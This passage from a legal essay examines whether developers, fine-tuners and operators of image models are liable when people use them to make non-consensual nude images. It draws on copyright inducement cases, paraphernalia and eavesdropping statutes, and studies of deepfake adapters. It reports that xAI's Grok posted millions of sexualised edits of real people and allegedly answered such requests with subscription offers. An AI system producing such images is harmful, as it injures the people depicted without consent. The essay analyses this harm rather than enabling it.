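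In May 2014, Stichting Brein, a Dutch foundation that protects copyright owners, asked Wullems to stop selling the player, and it sued him that July. EU law does not treat "the mere provision of physical facilities" as communicating a work to the public, but in *Brein v Filmspeler* (2017) the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that Wullems had done much more than provide equipment. He had installed the add-ons knowing what they gave access to, and without them buyers would have struggled to find the streaming sites, most of which changed address frequently. He also sold the player for profit, and its main attraction was access to unauthorised films. Selling it was therefore a communication to the public, which only the copyright owners could authorise.

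The Court used the advertising as evidence that Wullems knew what he was selling and that buyers generally knew they were watching unauthorised copies. Because the buyers' viewing was deliberate and harmed the copyright owners' lawful trade, the temporary copies their players made did not qualify for an exemption in EU law.

Wullems's business resembles an app that combines an open-weight image model with other people's adapters and sells the package as a way to undress women in photographs. The app's operator might not have trained anything, but it would still have selected the components, combined them and told customers what they were for. The developer of the underlying model would be more like the programmers who wrote the open-source player software, whom Brein did not sue. The comparison is limited because Filmspeler interprets a specific right in copyright law and relies on the pre-installed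 add-ons as well as the advertising. It does not hold that advertising alone would have made an ordinary media player unlawful.

### What Stability AI said about its model

The closest American case about an open-weight model is Andersen v. Stability AI, in which artists accuse Stability AI of inducing infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. They rely partly on a boast by Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

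Stability AI argued that the artists had merely relabelled a claim of direct infringement. If the model contained copies of their work, the company said, the artists were really complaining that it distributed those copies. In August 2024 the judge allowed the inducement claim to continue, explaining that whether the claim is one of direct or induced infringement depends on how the model works and how people outside the company use it (quoted in Sookman, 2024). The judge left any overlap between the two theories to summary judgment, when a court can decide a claim on the evidence without a trial.

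Mostaque's boast would be much weaker evidence under Hikma than StreamCast's advertisements. He made a striking claim about what the file can do, which might give somebody the idea of copying an artist's work, but he did not invite anyone to do so. An obvious alternative explanation is that a chief executive wanted to impress people with his company's technology. The boast may help the artists more in proving direct infringement, because it suggests that the model stores copies of their images.

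The judge ruled this way before both Hikma and Cox, which limited contributory copyright liability to inducement and services tailored to infringement. *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that he later moved the summary judgment hearing to 17 February 2027. He set that date before Cox too, so the hearing may be his first chance to test the claim against the new standard. Midjourney, another defendant, already relies on Cox in its separate dispute with the film studios. It argues that there is no evidence it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

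### Grok's "spicy" mode and the image surge

The events around Grok in the winter of 2025–26 are a rare case in which the dates of promotion and misuse can be compared. xAI ran Grok's image generator on its own servers rather than releasing it as an open-weight model, and Grok's account on the social network X published many of the images. xAI could therefore be liable for its own acts, without anyone having to prove that it induced its users. The case is still evidence of how promotion and misuse can coincide.

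xAI launched an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual content in August 2025. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI advertised the mode as a benefit of paid subscriptions, and dates the opening of Grok's image-editing feature to all X users to 24 December. Anyone could then reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok to alter it. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body.

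*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reports that Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

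The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced a higher estimate. It classified 12,995 (65%) of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the resulting estimate of about 3 million sexualised images among the 4.6 million from that period. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total. CCDH included images of men and children as well as women, and counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, which partly explains the gap between the estimates.

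Neither figure is a count of NCII. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users were probably editing pictures of themselves or of invented people. Even if only a small share of the images were non-consensual, the number of victims would be very large. By comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research showing that one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

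The reporters date the surge in interest to Musk's posts. The timing fits but does not prove that he caused it. Users had started making these requests in late December, so Musk may have been joining a trend already growing. The editing feature had been open to everyone for only a week, and word of it might have spread anyway. The before-and-after comparison covers images of every kind, so it does not show how much the sexualised share changed. The number of images fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, which suggests that free and easy access was part of the cause.

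Uncertainty about the cause matters less in law than one might expect, because under Grokster a claimant has to show the supplier's purpose and some resulting wrongs, but not how much of the total its advertising produced. Purpose would be harder to prove here. Adults may lawfully make sexual images of invented people or of themselves, so a "spicy" mode has an obvious innocent explanation, and Musk clearly consented to the picture he posted of himself. His posts promoted a type of edit that many people were making without the subject's consent, but promoting the edit is not quite the same as promoting its non-consensual use. A claimant would do better to focus on what happened after the abuse became public. The class action alleges that Grok answered some requests for sexualised edits by inviting the user to subscribe, which would mean that xAI was selling the feature to people whose requests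 had already shown what they wanted it for.

Regulators have not yet settled these matters. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) described the European Commission's investigation of X as unfinished on 3 December 2026. She argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She also links to a report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, though no court has found that he did.

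### How nudify services advertise

Services that exist to undress people in photographs usually advertise their purpose much more directly. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) examined 20 popular websites that offer this in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. Most explicitly offered to undress women rather than people in general. The sites advertised features ranging from removing clothes to placing the person in a sexual position.

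These services also rely on other people to advertise for them. In *A Revealing Picture* (2023), the network analysis company Graphika identified 34 providers whose websites drew more than 24 million visitors in one month. It found that spam containing referral links to such services had increased more than twentyfold on sites including Reddit and X since the start of that year. A service typically pays whoever posted the link for each new customer. An operator could therefore keep its own website vague while its paid promoters made explicit offers elsewhere. Paying promoters is an affirmative step, but a claimant would probably still have to show that the operator knew what they were saying or meant them to say it.

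A service's advertising reveals little about the intentions of the developer whose model it uses. If a nudify service runs on an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge, the service's slogans are not statements by the developer. The developer could adopt them by repeating them, linking to them approvingly or featuring the service as a success story.

### Six sentences on a model page

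Suppose someone fine-tunes an image model to alter clothing in photographs and publishes it for anyone to download. Other people use it to make fake nudes of women without their consent. The women sue the fine-tuner, and the court borrows the tests from Grokster and Hikma. The table lists six invented sentences that might have appeared on the model's page, with a judgment on each.

| Sentence | Is it encouragement? | Reason |
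|---|---|---|
| "Changes clothes, lighting and background while keeping the face consistent." | No | It describes a capability that clothing shops and film-makers want |
| "Released without a safety filter." | Not by itself | A missing filter only supports other evidence of intent |
| "Can generate full nudity." | Not by itself | Lawful adult art is an obvious alternative explanation |
| "Works on ordinary social media photos." | Doubtful | It may refer to image quality, or it may hint at using photographs of strangers |
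| "Your favourite undressing app is gone. We're still here." | Probably | It courts people who are looking for a replacement, as StreamCast did |
| "Still angry with your ex? Upload her photo and undress her." | Yes | It invites the reader to abuse a particular person |

The sentence about social media photos would be innocent on a page about restoring old family pictures. It would be much more incriminating on a page that also promised full nudity and displayed pairs of pictures, with a woman in office clothes on the left and the same woman naked on the right. Example images are statements too. Cooley points out that under Hikma a claimant can still rely on several statements taken together, if the combination shows affirmative encouragement. Adding more vague remarks does not in itself make them clear, but each can rule out an innocent explanation for the others.

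The meaning of the sentence about the closed app depends on what that app was known for. The Supreme Court could treat Napster's users as a market for infringement because Napster was notorious. Evidence in the earlier case against Napster had shown that 87% of the files on its network were copyrighted. If the authorities had closed the undressing app because its customers were making NCII, those customers would understand what an offer to replace it meant, even though the offer never mentions real people or consent. The same sentence would be harmless if the app had served only people editing their own pictures.

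It also matters who wrote the line. If a redistributor copied the model to a new page and added the line about the angry ex, that line would be evidence against the redistributor. It would not show what the fine-tuner wanted, and it would reveal even less about the original developer.

### Does the rule reward silence?

A rule that bases liability on encouragement gives suppliers a reason to say less. After Hikma, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish a model with a short technical description, delete any mention of sexual content and never comment on misuse. The model would be just as dangerous, and the public would know less about it.

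Hikma's lawyers answered part of this objection well. They argued that the appeals court was effectively requiring Hikma to discourage the patented use, whereas the statute prohibits only encouraging it. A duty to discourage uses would also be hard to limit, since almost any supplier could say more about how not to use its products.

Silence also protects a company less than it seems to. Under Grokster, courts can infer a company's purpose from its conduct and private messages, even when its public statements don't reveal it. So a bland model page would do little to protect a fine-tuner who privately helped a customer make fake nude images of a named woman. Silence also makes it harder for businesses that depend on abuse to attract customers, who have to find out somehow what the product is for.

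The objection is still partly right, because inducement law does not cover a developer that releases a capable model with weak safeguards and writes nothing incriminating, in public or in private. Holding that developer liable for the harm would require a different basis, such as negligence or a statutory duty.

### Can an honest warning count as an invitation?

A developer might also be punished for candour. OpenAI's model card warns that attackers could fine-tune away refusals, and someone looking for a model to misuse might read that as a recommendation. If a court considered only how readers might understand a statement, the most honest developers would face the greatest risk of liability.

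Hikma removes most of this danger. The patient leaflet in that case is a close parallel to a model card. It warned people with heart disease about side effects and acknowledged that doctors sometimes prescribe medicines for unlisted purposes, and the Court treated neither statement as encouragement. The Court also refused to count compliance with the law or normal industry practice as an affirmative step towards infringement, because that would leave manufacturers "between a rock and a hard place". Large AI developers now normally publish model cards, and a developer whose card describes known risks truthfully should be able to rely on the same reasoning.

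An honest developer still faces two risks. First, a warning proves that the developer knew about the danger, which could help a claimant who alleges negligence instead of inducement, especially if the developer tested for the problem and then ignored the results. Second, a warning can give too much detail. Grokster names "instructing how to engage in an infringing use" as a classic sign of intent, so a developer should report that a safeguard failed, and how often, without publishing instructions for defeating it. The developer can share those instructions privately with researchers who need them to check the result.

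Suppliers may also try to disguise an invitation as a warning, for example by writing "Do not use this to undress your ex" above a gallery of women before and after undressing. A court need not treat the disclaimer as sincere. Grokster appears to have emailed warnings to some users after copyright owners complained, but it never blocked anyone, and the warnings did not protect it. Hikma's disclaimers were more persuasive because they were accurate and nothing else in its materials contradicted them.

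## Legal tests for products designed for unlawful use

Even if a fine-tuner publishes a file without a description, the file can still be evidence of its purpose, because it may be useful for little except abuse. In copyright law, the Cox ruling recognises liability for services "tailored" to infringement, but the justices had little need to explain how to measure lawful use.

Older American laws on drug paraphernalia, eavesdropping devices and tools for breaking copy protection describe forbidden products in more detail. None of them covers a model that makes fake nudes, though legislatures have begun to write statutes aimed at AI abuse tools. The older laws are still useful because courts have had to apply them to products whose makers claimed an innocent purpose.

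| Law | Wording | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, after Cox | "tailored to that infringement" | Whether the service has a substantial lawful use |
| Circumvention tools (section 1201) | "primarily designed or produced" to circumvent, or with "only limited commercially significant purpose" otherwise, or "marketed" for it | Any one of design, actual use or marketing |
| Covert interception devices (section 2512) | Design makes the device "primarily useful" for surreptitious interception | Design, plus what the seller knew or had reason to know |
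| Drug paraphernalia (federal statute) | "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs | Design or likely use, plus the seller's knowledge |
| Drug paraphernalia (a village ordinance) | "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs | The maker's design or the retailer's intent |

### Tools for breaking copy protection

Circumvention means getting around a technical lock on a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, applies to anyone who makes, imports, provides or offers to the public a circumvention tool, even if the tool is free.

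*Copyright Law of the United States* sets out the section's three descriptions in full, and a tool that meets any one of them is unlawful. The first covers a tool that its maker designed mainly to circumvent, even if nobody advertises it. The second covers a tool that has little other commercial purpose. The third covers a tool marketed for circumvention, either by the supplier or by somebody acting in concert with the supplier and with the supplier's knowledge.

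This is much stricter than the Sony test, because a circumvention tool with a real but commercially minor lawful use fails section 1201.

In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), film studios used the section against people who had posted DeCSS, a small program that unlocked DVDs. The judge found that its programmers had designed it primarily to circumvent the discs' encryption. The defendants argued that the programmers had only wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, a free operating system. The judge considered this motive irrelevant to whether posting the program was lawful.

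That reasoning is hard to apply to an image model. Breaking the lock was what Congress wanted to prevent, so the judge could identify the program's purpose from what it did. Removing the clothes from a picture of an adult is usually wrong only without that person's consent, and the software works the same way with or without it. An expert who inspects an adapter can tell what it does, but not whose photographs people will use it on.

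Section 1201 probably does not cover removing a language model's refusals either, because a refusal limits what the model writes and does not usually control access to a copyrighted work.

### Disguised microphones and stalkerware

Eavesdropping law faced the same problem, because a microphone works the same way whether or not the speaker has agreed to be recorded. Section 2512 of the U.S. Code, *Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising of wire, oral, or electronic communication intercepting devices prohibited*, focuses on design. It is a crime to ship a device across state lines while "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it primarily useful for surreptitious interception.

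The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* gives examples from the statute's legislative history. The ban applies to a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and to microphones disguised as wristwatches, tie clips, fountain pens or staplers. It does not apply to the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although these can also pick up people who don't know that anyone is listening. The disguise distinguishes the banned devices, because it is of little use to somebody recording openly.

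A court could similarly look for features of a model that matter mainly when the person shown has not consented. A film studio that needs a nude digital double of a consenting actor can ask the actor for reference pictures. Someone who wants a fake nude of a stranger usually has only clothed photographs, so a tool that needs nothing else is particularly useful for that purpose. This feature is weaker evidence than a microphone in an olive, because consenting people may also find it convenient.

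Stalkerware is the software equivalent of a disguised microphone. Someone installs it on another person's phone to secretly read their messages or track their movements. Lee (2026), in *Stalkerware Vendor's Guilty Plea*, calls a consumer spyware vendor's plea a rare win for the US government and stresses that such cases are legally difficult. One likely difficulty is that parents and employers may lawfully monitor some phones, so a vendor can dispute that its app is "primarily" useful for covert interception.

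A prosecutor can avoid that dispute by relying on the vendor's advertising. Section 2512 also bans advertising any device for surreptitious interception, and the Justice Department notes that this ban applies even if the device is not primarily useful for that purpose. A vendor that advertised an ordinary monitoring app with the slogan "Read her texts without her knowing" could break the law no matter how many parents bought it.

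### Pipes, paper clips and razor blades

The drug cases deal most fully with ordinary objects that some people misuse. In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began requiring a $150 licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Licensed shops also had to record each buyer's name and address. The Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, challenged the ordinance as too vague.

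In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a shop called The Flipside. The Court said that "designed for use" refers to the features a manufacturer gives an object, regardless of the shopkeeper's intent. Roach clips, which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, met this description, but ordinary pipes did not. "Marketed for use" refers to how a retailer deliberately displays its goods. The Flipside had put *High Times* magazine and the book *The Pleasures of Cocaine* close to its pipes and coloured rolling papers. A nearby sign said customers had to be 18 to buy "head supplies", "head" being slang for a frequent drug user.

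In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the phrase "primarily intended" for use with drugs, in a federal statute, referred to the seller's own intentions. Lana Acty, whose shop in Iowa sold bongs, scales and powders for diluting drugs and advertised "Coke Kits" and "Free Base Kits", argued that it did. The majority held that the phrase refers to an item's likely use. Most of the factors Congress told courts to consider concerned how people actually use an item. Congress had also left out the seller's own statements about use, which were on the list in the model law it was adapting.

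A bong counts as drug paraphernalia whatever its seller believes, because its other uses, such as holding flowers, are contrived. Scales and razor blades are not automatically paraphernalia, but those in a particular shop may be, depending on how the shop displays and sells them.

To convict a seller, prosecutors must also prove the seller knew that customers in general were likely to use the item with drugs. They do not have to prove the seller knew what any particular customer would do. The majority refused to require proof that the seller's purpose was for customers to take drugs. It reasoned that sellers want to sell and are indifferent to what happens afterwards, so under that requirement anyone selling bongs could escape conviction by proving indifference.

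In the gun case and in Cox, by contrast, general knowledge about customers was not enough. One reason for the difference is that Congress had made selling paraphernalia an offence in itself, so the Court did not have to decide whether Acty had joined in her customers' crimes. A gun maker also knows only that some of its customers are criminals, while a bong seller knows that most will use the product unlawfully. The maker of an adapter could be in either position, depending on what the adapter does.

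Justice Scalia, joined by two others, agreed that Acty was guilty but thought that a seller's intent should also be enough to make an item paraphernalia. In one of his examples, a drugstore owner shows a customer how to take drugs with a drinking straw or a razor blade. The majority replied that the test is how customers generally are likely to use an item, so a box of paper clips does not become paraphernalia because one customer mentions roach clips. If a fine-tuner published an ordinary portrait adapter and privately helped one user make fake nudes of a classmate, the adapter would still be a portrait tool under the majority's approach, though the fine-tuner may well be liable for helping that user.

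Both cases left some uncertainty about objects with many uses. In Hoffman Estates, the village's attorney, president and police chief gave confused testimony about which items the ordinance covered. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a risk of unfair enforcement, but thought the risk smaller when officials look at marketing instead of judging each object's design. The statute in Acty's case gave sellers more guidance by listing 15 forbidden items, setting out eight factors for judging others and exempting traditional tobacco products. A law on model files would probably need similar guidance, because a police officer cannot identify an abusive adapter by looking at the file.

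### The Samourai Wallet prosecution

Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill ran Samourai Wallet, a phone app that made bitcoin payments harder to trace. One feature, Whirlpool, mixed different users' coins in batches, and another, Ricochet, added unnecessary intermediate transfers. In April 2024, prosecutors charged both men with conspiring to launder money and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The prosecutors alleged that the men had designed both features to help criminals hide where their money came from (IRS, *Founders and CEO of cryptocurrency mixing service arrested and charged*, 2024).

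The founders' own statements made it hard to believe their explanation that Samourai was a privacy service, although people can have lawful reasons for keeping payments private. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) describes how Hill recommended Whirlpool to a darknet forum user who had asked for secure ways to "clean dirty BTC". Rodriguez had publicly urged the hackers of a social media platform to send their proceeds to the service, and in a private message he described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin". The company's marketing materials listed "Dark/Grey Market participants" among its expected customers.

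Rodriguez and Hill both pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed this evidence. Prosecutors announced the pleas on 6 August 2025, in the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025). The judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison on 6 November and Hill to four years on 19 November, and fined each of them $250,000.

The two men had conspired to run a business that knowingly transmitted criminal proceeds. Their server coordinated the transactions, and they took fees. The case did not establish that mixing software is unlawful in itself. A fine-tuner who uploads a file and has no further contact with users does nothing comparable, but the operator of a nudify website, who processes each photograph for a fee, is much closer to the two men's position.

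The case also shows how hard it is to measure lawful use. More than $2 billion passed through the two features. The 2024 charges alleged over $100 million in criminal proceeds, roughly 5% of that sum. By the sentencing, the figure had risen to over $237 million, roughly 12%. The authorities had already seized Samourai's servers when they announced the charges, so the increase probably reflects further tracing rather than a change in who used the service. Nobody had traced the other 88% to a crime, but that does not make it lawful. The size of that share did not protect the founders either, because their offence depended on what they knew they were transmitting, not on whether most of their business was criminal.

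### What to measure in a model

Most use of a downloaded model is private, so estimates of how much of it is lawful will be even rougher. Investigators can study the images people post, the requests they make in public and the forums that recommend a file. Each source is skewed, since people tend to show their lawful work openly and share abusive images in closed groups. A court would do better to treat a percentage as one piece of evidence than to set a numerical threshold. It should also count only actual uses of the file, since almost anything has a conceivable harmless use.

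A derivative usually keeps most of the base model's abilities, so a long list of its lawful uses may reveal nothing about why anyone altered it. Comparing the derivative with the base model is more informative. If the base model already draws landscapes well and the derivative differs only in its ability to undress people in images, the landscapes are irrelevant to the purpose of the alteration. If the derivative is a compressed copy, the comparison may show only that it can run on cheaper hardware.

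Courts could also consider whether a less dangerous version would serve lawful users equally well. This question is not an explicit part of any test in the table, but the treatment of microphones suggests why it is useful. Sports broadcasters need to pick up distant sound, but they do not need to hide a microphone in a tie clip. If lawful users would lose nothing without a dangerous feature, their needs do little to explain why the maker included it.

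This argument has limits. Someone can nearly always imagine a safer product, and under Grokster a missing safeguard does not prove inducement by itself. It is therefore better to treat the availability of a safer version as evidence of what a product is for than to impose a separate duty to build the safest version possible.

### The adapter alone or with its base model

All these measurements depend on which product a court examines. Suppose that in one month people make 1,000,000 images with an image model, 20,000 of them using an adapter that enables it to undress people in photographs. Of those 20,000, 18,000 are fake nudes of people who did not consent. Of the other 980,000 images, 4,900 are abusive.

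| Product examined | Images made | Abusive images | Lawful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter alone | 20,000 | 18,000 | 10% |
| The adapter together with its base model | 1,000,000 | 22,900 | 97.7% |

Examined alone, the adapter would fail a test like the one for paraphernalia if its distributor knew how people were likely to use it. It would probably also count as "primarily useful" for abuse. Copyright's tailoring test is easier to pass, because 2,000 lawful images a month might be a substantial lawful use even though they are a tenth of the total. Examined together with its base model, the adapter would pass every test that depends on use, but the distributor could still be liable for how they marketed it.

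Suppose the fine-tuner merges the adapter into the base model and publishes the result. People use it to make the same 20,000 images, plus 180,000 landscapes and product photographs. The lawful share is now 182,000 out of 200,000, or 91%. But the unaltered model could have made the 180,000 ordinary images too. Of the 20,000 images that depend on the alteration, only 10% are lawful. If courts counted the other 180,000, anyone could make an abusive adapter look mostly lawful by packaging it with a useful model.

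A safer version might reduce the figure further. If 1,600 of the 2,000 lawful images show invented adults, the people making them could instead use an adapter that creates such images from text, without altering photographs. Only the other 400 lawful images, or 2% of the original adapter's use, would need the ability to undress a person in a photograph. These might be pictures that adults make of themselves.

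Some legal authority supports examining the adapter alone. Section 1201 applies to any technology, product or device and to any "component, or part thereof". In the NVIDIA case, the court considered the scripts that allegedly fetched pirated books separately from the rest of the toolkit. The ordinance in Hoffman Estates applied to The Flipside's roach clips even though the shop also sold records. But none of these authorities concerns a model adapter, and a defendant could fairly object that an adapter does nothing without its base model. Examining parts separately can also go too far, since a claimant who considered only the point of a kitchen knife could argue that the knife was designed for unlawful use.

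A reasonable limit is to examine a component separately only if someone distributed or added it separately. An adapter is a file with its own author and usually its own page, so its author should answer for what it adds. The base model's ability to draw human bodies is spread across its weights, and the developer supplied that ability only as part of the whole model. That model does not become an undressing tool because people used a third party's adapter to make 18,000 abusive images.

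For an app, the product is what its customers can use. If a website runs the base model and the adapter but only lets visitors upload a photograph and press a button marked "undress", the model's ability to generate landscapes is no defence, because visitors cannot use the site to make them.

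## Image models fine-tuned to depict real people or remove clothing

Real adapters do not come with usage figures like the invented ones above, so anyone judging an adapter has to rely on its training data, its maker's description and what people say they do with it. Researchers have gathered a good deal of this evidence, mostly from Civitai, the main site for sharing image models.

### How an adapter captures one person

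A general image model can draw many combinations of faces, bodies, clothes and lighting because its developer trained it on a huge collection of captioned pictures. It usually cannot draw a particular private person, but a fine-tuner can add that ability by training an adapter on pictures of the person, captioned with a chosen word. After training, the word reliably produces whatever the pictures have in common.

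*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026) gives a simplified formula for how an adapter changes one layer of the model. The adapter adds γ(a · x)w to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input, a is the cue that switches the adapter on, w is the learned subject and γ is a strength setting. If the prompt contains the chosen word, x lines up with a, so a · x is large and the layer pushes the picture towards the person's face. Without that word, a · x is close to zero and the picture is much the same as it would be without the adapter.

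A small set of pictures is enough because the base model can already draw faces in general, including how skin reflects light and how a head looks in profile. Training only has to add what distinguishes this face from others, and very few numbers can store that difference. *Adapters as Data* (2026) draws on a collection of 64,974 adapters of the smallest possible kind, in which grid B has one column and grid A has one row. In the layer of 16.8 million weights described earlier, such an adapter would hold 8,192 numbers. Each adapter in the collection reproduces an invented face, so a likeness adapter need not depict a real person.

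The same procedure can capture a type of image, because the model learns to reproduce whatever the training pictures have in common, such as one woman in many settings or one pose across many women. People can reuse and share the resulting adapter, which may be why most of the paid requests on Civitai studied in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) asked for adapters.

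### Nearly 35,000 models of identifiable people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best-known count of models for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake depictions of identifiable people. It found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 each. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised that training took 15 minutes on a home computer.

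The label "celebrity" was applied loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags suggesting that the person was known from Instagram, and one such person had fewer than 10,000 followers. About half of the 2,804 accounts had published only one model, but a small group was very active, including one account that had published 975.

Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer family of open-weight image models, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They removed little-used models and plain copies, then sorted the remaining 15,349 by hand using names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. That percentage applies to this hand-sorted group, not to all 34,439 "Celebrity" models, though 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women. Civitai hosted about nine times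 as many of the hand-sorted deepfake models as Hugging Face did.

The researchers could judge what uploaders wanted only from the models' names, tags and descriptions. Civitai did not allow explicit pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to advertise that a model could make them. Only 77 of the "Celebrity" models had a tag for nudity, but 14.5% had a tag describing the subject as sexy, and 2,975 had a tag for pornographic performers. One uploader explained that the model's results would tend to be explicit because the training pictures were.

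Descriptions of the "Celebrity" models referred to pornography 765 times, but that count can mislead because some of the references were requests not to make any. Hawkins and colleagues also found no mention of the depicted person's consent in any model description they examined. This does not prove that nobody had consented, but a person who had commissioned an adapter of herself would have had little reason to hide her consent.

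For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not tell how many of the models produce convincing nudes or how many of the people who downloaded them tried to make any. One download may have led to thousands of abusive pictures or to none. The count also depends on accurate tagging and leaves out anything people share privately.

### A second count and the evidence in training records

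Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million images from Civitai over almost the same two years. Of these models, 33,804 adapters, or 15% of the total, carried a "person of interest" flag, which marks models that imitate a real individual. After merging adapters of the same person and dropping unclear cases, they had 16,078 names. The two studies must have counted many of the same files, so adding their totals would count those files twice, but their close agreement makes the figure of roughly 34,000 more credible.

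Wagner and Cetinic also report that the share of posted images rated above Civitai's safest level rose from 41% to 80% in two years. The higher levels start with revealing clothing and include violence, so the figure does not measure how many images were pornographic or non-consensual.

For a court, the most useful evidence in adapter files may be the training captions that some of them retain. Among the 40,000 most downloaded items on the site, about half of those with readable captions had at least one sexual term. About 5.6% contained words commonly used for sexualised drawings of young children. An uploader who writes a bland description may forget that the captions exist. But software often writes the captions, and the most popular captioning programs use an anime site's vocabulary, which includes many sexual terms. A term in a caption may therefore reflect the program's mistake rather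 than what the picture showed.

Many files have no detailed records. Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 adapters from a large hosting site and found a full training record in only 21%. Uploaders can also alter or delete these records. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes ignoring an adapter's description and searching for the prompts that most strongly match its weights. An investigator would then compare the pictures these prompts produce with and without the adapter.

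That approach does not work for CSAM, because generating a picture to check it may be a crime. Africa and colleagues avoid generating anything. Using ordinary faces as a lawful substitute, they trained a classifier to tell from an adapter's weights alone whether its subjects were children, youths or adults. It scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from two universities and the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes a method that feeds random noise into models and records their internal responses. It identified all 126 CSAM adapters in the test, which remained with organisations authorised to hold them, and wrongly flagged up to about 4% of other adapters. The sample of CSAM adapters was small, and the researchers caution against expecting near-perfect results in practice.

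These methods could show that a maker trained an adapter on something its description conceals, which is good evidence of design. They cannot show whether an adult in the pictures consented, because an adapter that a performer made of herself could look the same as one that a stranger made from her films.

### What researchers found in 2026

Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a later study covering eight model-sharing sites up to 31 May 2026, searched the sites with 99 keywords and used an AI model to classify the models' descriptions. It found 23,947 models advertised for something that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. Of these, 935 were for real people's likenesses and 1,105 for minors in sexual contexts. The total also includes a great deal of lawful adult material and 9,065 models associated with copyright or similar infringement.

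The counts of 34,439 and 935 likeness models do not show a decline, because the two studies counted different things. Hawkins and colleagues counted everything with a particular tag, which gave the total of 34,439. Wang and colleagues counted only models that turned up in a search for prohibited uses and were openly advertised for them, and they describe their total of 935 as a lower bound. They also left out models that only edit existing pictures, which probably excludes many tools for undressing people in photographs.

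Those tools may now matter more than likeness adapters. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes posted over 41 days in early 2026 on an adult board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They estimate that 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, using a classifier that was right about 88% of the time in a small test. Yet nearly all the sexual likeness adapters that users shared there were of famous women. Ordinary people have fewer pictures online, but a user can target them with a tool that needs only one photograph. Users of this board request fakes of specific people, including people they know, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Still, a law that covered only likeness adapters would miss the tools used against many of these victims.

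### Four types of image derivative

The derivatives in these studies fall into four broad types. The table's last column gives the likely result if a statute applied the earlier tests of design, likely use and marketing to image models.

| Type | What it adds to the base model | Possible lawful uses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness adapter with a neutral description | One person's appearance | Self-portraits, film, parody | Passes unless other evidence shows an abusive purpose |
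| Likeness adapter tagged or described for sexual use | One person's appearance, offered for sexual images | Erotic work by the person shown | Usually fails if a real person has not consented |
| General nudity adapter | Unclothed adult bodies, but nobody in particular | Adult art, pornography with invented adults | Passes |
| Model built to undress photographs or produce CSAM | Removal of clothes from a real picture, or sexual images of children | Few for undressing, none for realistic CSAM | Fails |

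**Likeness adapters with neutral descriptions** are the hardest to judge. Under a test like the one for drug paraphernalia, a neutral description would not protect an adapter that most people were likely to use for abuse. Suspicion is reasonable because the subjects are overwhelmingly women and nobody mentions consent. But fans also make ordinary pictures of actresses, and no study has measured what share of the people who download these adapters use them for each purpose. Without that evidence, a court could not fairly presume that every maker meant to enable abuse.

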